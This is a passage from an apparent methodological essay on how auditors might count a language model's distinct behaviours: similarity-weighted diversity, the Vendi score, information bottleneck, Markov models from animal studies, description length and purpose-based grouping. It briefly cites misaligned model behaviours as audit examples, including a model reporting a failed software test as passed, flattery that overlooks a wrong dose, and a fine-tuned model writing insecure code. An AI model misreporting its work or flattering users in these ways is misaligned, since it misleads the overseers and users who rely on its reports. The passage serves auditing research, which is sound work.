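Suppose a model has three equally common behaviours: compliments to nurses, compliments to teachers, and refusals. The two kinds of compliment have a similarity of 0.9, and neither resembles a refusal. Each of the nine ordered pairs has a weight of 1/9, so the sum is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/9 = 0.533, and the effective number is its reciprocal, 1.875. If we merged the compliments into one behaviour with a share of two thirds, the effective number would be 1.8. Splitting the compliments therefore raises the count by only 0.075. If the formula ignored similarity, the same split would raise the count from 1.8 to 3.

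Researchers can use this method without dividing the cases into kinds. Leinster and Cobbold suggest doing so for microbes, which are hard to divide into species. For a language model, a team could draw random pairs of replies, average their similarities and take the reciprocal. An average of 0.02 would give an effective number of 50. But the result depends heavily on how the team scores unrelated replies. If every unrelated pair gets 0.1 instead of 0, the effective number cannot exceed 10, however varied the replies are.

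The choice of similarities can also reverse a ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compare six species of butterfly in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If all species are treated as entirely distinct, the effective number of species is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, it is 2.4 in the canopy and 2.8 in the understorey, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. Leinster and Cobbold chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but any similarity above about 0.2 reverses the ranking. Two teams could therefore choose quite different similarities and still agree on which community is more diverse.

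### From effective numbers to coverage

Dividing the effective number of the behaviours found by the effective number of all of them does not measure how much of the repertoire an auditor has found, because the result can exceed 100%. An auditor who had found only the compliments to nurses and the refusals would have found two entirely distinct behaviours, and 2/1.875 is 107%. Leaving out the compliments to teachers makes the sample more even, which raises the effective number.

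The formula above is one of a family, whose members differ in how much weight they give to rare species. The member that gives them the most weight, called order 0, is better suited to coverage because it is a sum with one term for each species:

effective number of order 0 = Σ pᵢ / (share of individuals similar to species i)

The share in the denominator counts each individual in proportion to its similarity to species i. For compliments to nurses, this share is (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633, so they contribute 0.333/0.633 = 0.53. Compliments to teachers also contribute 0.53, and refusals contribute 1, for a total of 2.05. An auditor who has found one kind of compliment and the refusals gets 1.53/2.05, or 74%. An auditor who has found both kinds of compliment but no refusals gets 51%. Count coverage would be 67% for both, although the first auditor has seen much more of what the model does.

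### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt the ecologists' idea to machine learning. They take n samples, such as a model's replies, make a table of the similarity of every pair, and divide the table by n. They then calculate

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the variety lies along each of several independent directions. In the example with compliments and refusals, the eigenvalues are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, and the score is 2.16. It would be 3 if all three behaviours were distinct and 1.89 if we merged the compliments.

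The two methods can disagree even when they start from the same similarities. Suppose replies can be warm or cold and long or short, and each property two replies share adds 0.5 to their similarity. In one sample, half the replies are warm and long and the other half are cold and short. In another, all four combinations are equally common. Leinster and Cobbold's effective number is 2 for both samples, because the average similarity is 0.5 in each. The Vendi score is 2 for the first sample and 2.83 for the second, because it also depends on whether the properties vary together.

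A team also has to decide how much rare items should count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of scores that give rare items different weights, and recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity. For the compliments and refusals, the score is 2.85 at order 0.1 and 1.58 at infinite order. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the Vendi score to the skills that agents acquire through reinforcement learning, where the designer also has to decide in what respect two skills are similar.

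### Units that predict what comes next

Another approach is to keep a distinction between two behaviours only if it helps to predict something. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, makes this precise. It looks for groups, Z, that make the following as large as possible:

score = I(Z; later behaviour) − β × I(Z; current behaviour)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. The first term measures how well the group predicts what happens later. The second measures how much detail the group retains about what is happening now, and β sets how heavily to penalise that detail.

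Suppose a model has four equally common kinds of reply: mild praise, effusive praise, mild criticism and harsh criticism. In any one conversation it either praises throughout or criticises throughout, but the intensity varies at random from reply to reply:

| Groups | Bits about the current reply | Bits about the next reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2β |
| Praise and criticism | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
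| Everything together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two groups score best for any β between 0 and 1, because the intensity of one reply doesn't help predict the next. If intensity did help a little, so that four groups gave 1.1 bits of information about the next reply, four groups would score best for β below 0.1 and two for β between 0.1 and 1. The number of behaviours would then depend on the value someone chose for β.

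Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016), in *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, applied this method to 59 fruit flies, each filmed for an hour. A program had identified 117 distinct movements, such as grooming the right wing. The researchers sorted these into 2 to 25 groups, chosen to predict what a fly would do from one to 5,000 movements later. Fine groups helped to predict the near future, but coarse groups were enough for the distant future, so the number of groups worth keeping depends on how far ahead one wants to predict.

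The method did not require the groups to nest, but they mostly did, with larger numbers of groups coming from splits of existing ones. If a language model's behaviours nested in the same way, a team that had measured coverage with a fine list of behaviours could recalculate it for a coarser list. But a fly in a bare arena has little to respond to, while a model's next reply depends heavily on what the user writes. Unless researchers took the prompts into account, their groups might reflect the users as much as the model.

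### Markov models of behaviour

In *Q&A*, Datta (2019) describes MoSeq, a program that divides a mouse's movements into "syllables" lasting about a third of a second on average. It uses a Markov model, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. In a typical half-hour recording, about 40 syllables account for 95% of the mouse's behaviour. Datta says there is "no fixed answer" to how many syllables there are, because MoSeq identifies more of them when it has more data. MoSeq also allows only one syllable at a time, so it would need a separate syllable for walking while chewing gum. Applied to a language model, the same rule would require a separate unit for flattering a user in French.

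Weinreb, Thamarai Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks*, added a second level of states that last for seconds or longer. Every syllable can occur in every state, but each state has its own probabilities for which syllable follows which (Datta Lab, *Why is my mouse doing that?*, 2026). A persona could work similarly, with the same kinds of reply following one another in a different pattern. The mice had few states, but a couple more appeared when the researchers put new objects in the arena or let mice interact, so even this coarser count depends on the situations in the sample.

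Vastola and Rajan show how a Markov model can link the number of behaviours to a time scale. In one of their examples, an animal switches quickly between "more awake" and "less awake", but only slowly between these and sleep. Three states matter over short periods, but effectively only two, awake and asleep, matter over long ones. In the mouse model, the slowest changes came from transitions between the higher-level states.

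Vastola and Rajan also define two measures of how many dimensions behaviour has, which usually differed for the mice. They concede that both measures depend on how researchers divide behaviour. An animal's behaviour would look simple if the only categories were "active" and "inactive", and would probably look complex if there were very many. Adding a level of states therefore helps researchers organise a list of behaviours but not decide what belongs on it.

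Predictive accuracy alone cannot determine the unit either. Datta notes that a deep neural network would almost certainly predict a mouse's behaviour better than MoSeq does, but would not divide that behaviour into readable parts. The best predictor of a language model is a copy of the model, which doesn't provide a list of behaviours.

### Description length

A similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity can set the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The minimum description length principle is to choose the dictionary that, for a given accuracy, gives the shortest description of a model's activations as a list of active latents and their strengths. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied the principle to other kinds of dictionary.

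Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper limit on the length:

bits per token = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active latents, D is the size of the dictionary, and B is the number of bits needed for each latent's strength. A published dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. With B = 7, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would then be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.)

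To choose a dictionary, researchers set a tolerance for error and train dictionaries of different sizes that meet it. They then round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, calculate the length of each message and pick the dictionary with the shortest one. Ayonrinde and colleagues ran this procedure on images of handwritten digits. The best dictionary had latents for pen strokes, which many digits share. Larger dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and smaller ones had latents for fragments.

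The principle also gives a rule for when to add a latent for a combination. Suppose the activations represent nursing on 10% of tokens and praise on 10%. The figures below are the average number of bits per token needed to say which latents are active:

| Tokens with both nursing and praise | Separate latents for nursing and praise | A third latent for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
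| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The extra latent is worth having only if nursing and praise often occur together, but the usual sparsity penalty would favour it whether or not they do.

The size that comes out of the procedure still depends on the tolerance. We can apply the formula, again with B = 7, to four of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained:

| Latents in the dictionary | Bits per token | Reconstruction error |
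|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 858 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 1.14 |

The smallest dictionary always has the shortest message, so the best choice is the smallest one that meets the tolerance. A team that accepts an error of 3 should choose 768 latents, and a team that accepts only 1.2 should choose 98,304. The comparison is rough because nobody trained these dictionaries to a common error, but it shows that two teams could easily use denominators that differ by a factor of 128.

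Description length may also favour blocks of several dimensions over ordinary latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used it to compare the two in models that process images and found that, at a fixed accuracy, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Counting blocks would produce a different list from counting latents, and neither list would necessarily consist of canonical units.

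### Letting the purpose decide

Researchers could instead start from what they intend to do with the list. Two cases are then the same behaviour if the same decision or remedy fits both. Take an auditor who has to decide whether a company may release a model, and a developer who has to fix its faults:

| What the model does | Auditor's decision | Developer's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters a nurse but gives her correct advice | Allow release | Remove flattering examples from the training data |
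| Flatters a surgeon and overlooks a wrong dose | Block release | Remove flattering examples from the training data |
| Accepts a plumber's unsafe wiring plan | Block release | Add examples of correcting users |
| Reports a failed software test as passed | Block release | Stop rewarding unverified reports of success |

The auditor counts two behaviours and the developer counts three. Neither list is a refinement of the other, because the developer treats the first two cases as one behaviour while the auditor separates them, and the auditor treats the last three as one behaviour while the developer splits them. If one case is enough to find a behaviour, a method that has found only the first two cases has a count coverage of 100% for the auditor and 33% for the developer.

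A developer can test these groupings by experiment. In the worst-affected AuditBench model, correcting the training data removed the invented user messages, so a developer would count them all as one fault. Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice did not fully remove its tendency to write insecure code, so it would need a separate entry.

Grouping cases by remedy does not always put each case in exactly one group. One remedy may work for cases A and B and another for B and C, which leaves B in two groups. The count also depends on which remedies are available. Withdrawing the model would deal with every fault, so a developer who allowed that remedy would count only one behaviour. The developer therefore has to set the list of remedies in advance and state which one takes priority when several would work.

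With this approach, researchers can count a model's behaviours only for a given purpose, not overall. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether newer models have larger repertoires. Researchers could still compare two models by using the same decisions for both, but the count would leave out differences that lead to the same decision. A list based on known remedies might also leave out faults that nobody has yet learned to fix.

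Leinster and Cobbold answer a similar objection about diversity by accepting that it depends on which characteristics matter. Strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across their whole genomes, but much more varied in the part that determines how the immune system recognises them. An immunity researcher has good reason to compare only that part. The same reply works fairly well for behaviours, since people who ask for a coverage figure usually have a decision to make, which can help determine which differences matter.

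For some decisions, the number of behaviours hardly matters. If an auditor deciding whether a model can be released finds one case that blocks release, finding more will not change the decision. If the auditor finds none, they need to know how common such cases could still be. If 3,000 independently sampled transcripts contain no blocking case, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar conversations contains one. This bound depends on the sample and on the rule for blocking release, but not on how finely anyone divides the model's other behaviour.

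### Would two teams get the same denominator?

Research on flies provides a partial test. *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior* (Alba, Berman and colleagues, 2020) involved all three researchers from the 2016 study and also analysed 59 flies, but it started with 123 movements instead of 117. It also changed the bottleneck formula so that each group had to predict the later group instead of the later movement. The best division into two groups had been almost exactly moving and idling under the earlier formula, but the new one grouped walking with idling and put a range of faster movements in the other group. Even with shared researchers and only a modest change in method, both the starting list and the main division were different.

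Two teams would have to agree on a good deal beforehand:

| Method | What the teams must agree on | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage curve | The sample and the distance measure | The value of e they use for a single figure |
| Similarity-weighted count | The sample, the similarities, the formula and its order | Nothing, because the rest is arithmetic |
| Information bottleneck | The starting list, what to predict, how far ahead, and β | Groupings that result from different random starts |
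| Description length | The layer, the training method and the tolerance | Which latents the dictionary contains |
| Purpose | The decisions or remedies, and a rule for cases that fit several | How people apply the rule |

Agreeing only on the name of one of these methods does not guarantee that teams will use the same denominator. Even teams with the same denominator may not be counting the same behaviours. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so two teams could each report that they had examined half of 131,000 latents and still have looked at largely different features.

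Purpose-based lists may be easier to reproduce if they are short. People who labelled records of agents with the Act-ONOMY catalogue agreed much better on its ten actions than on its 120 leaf categories. They were describing behaviour, though, and people might agree more or less often when deciding whether a case should block release. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same transcripts and written release rules, then comparing how they sorted each case. A company can write such rules before an audit begins, which is much easier than specifying in advance how similar any two replies are.
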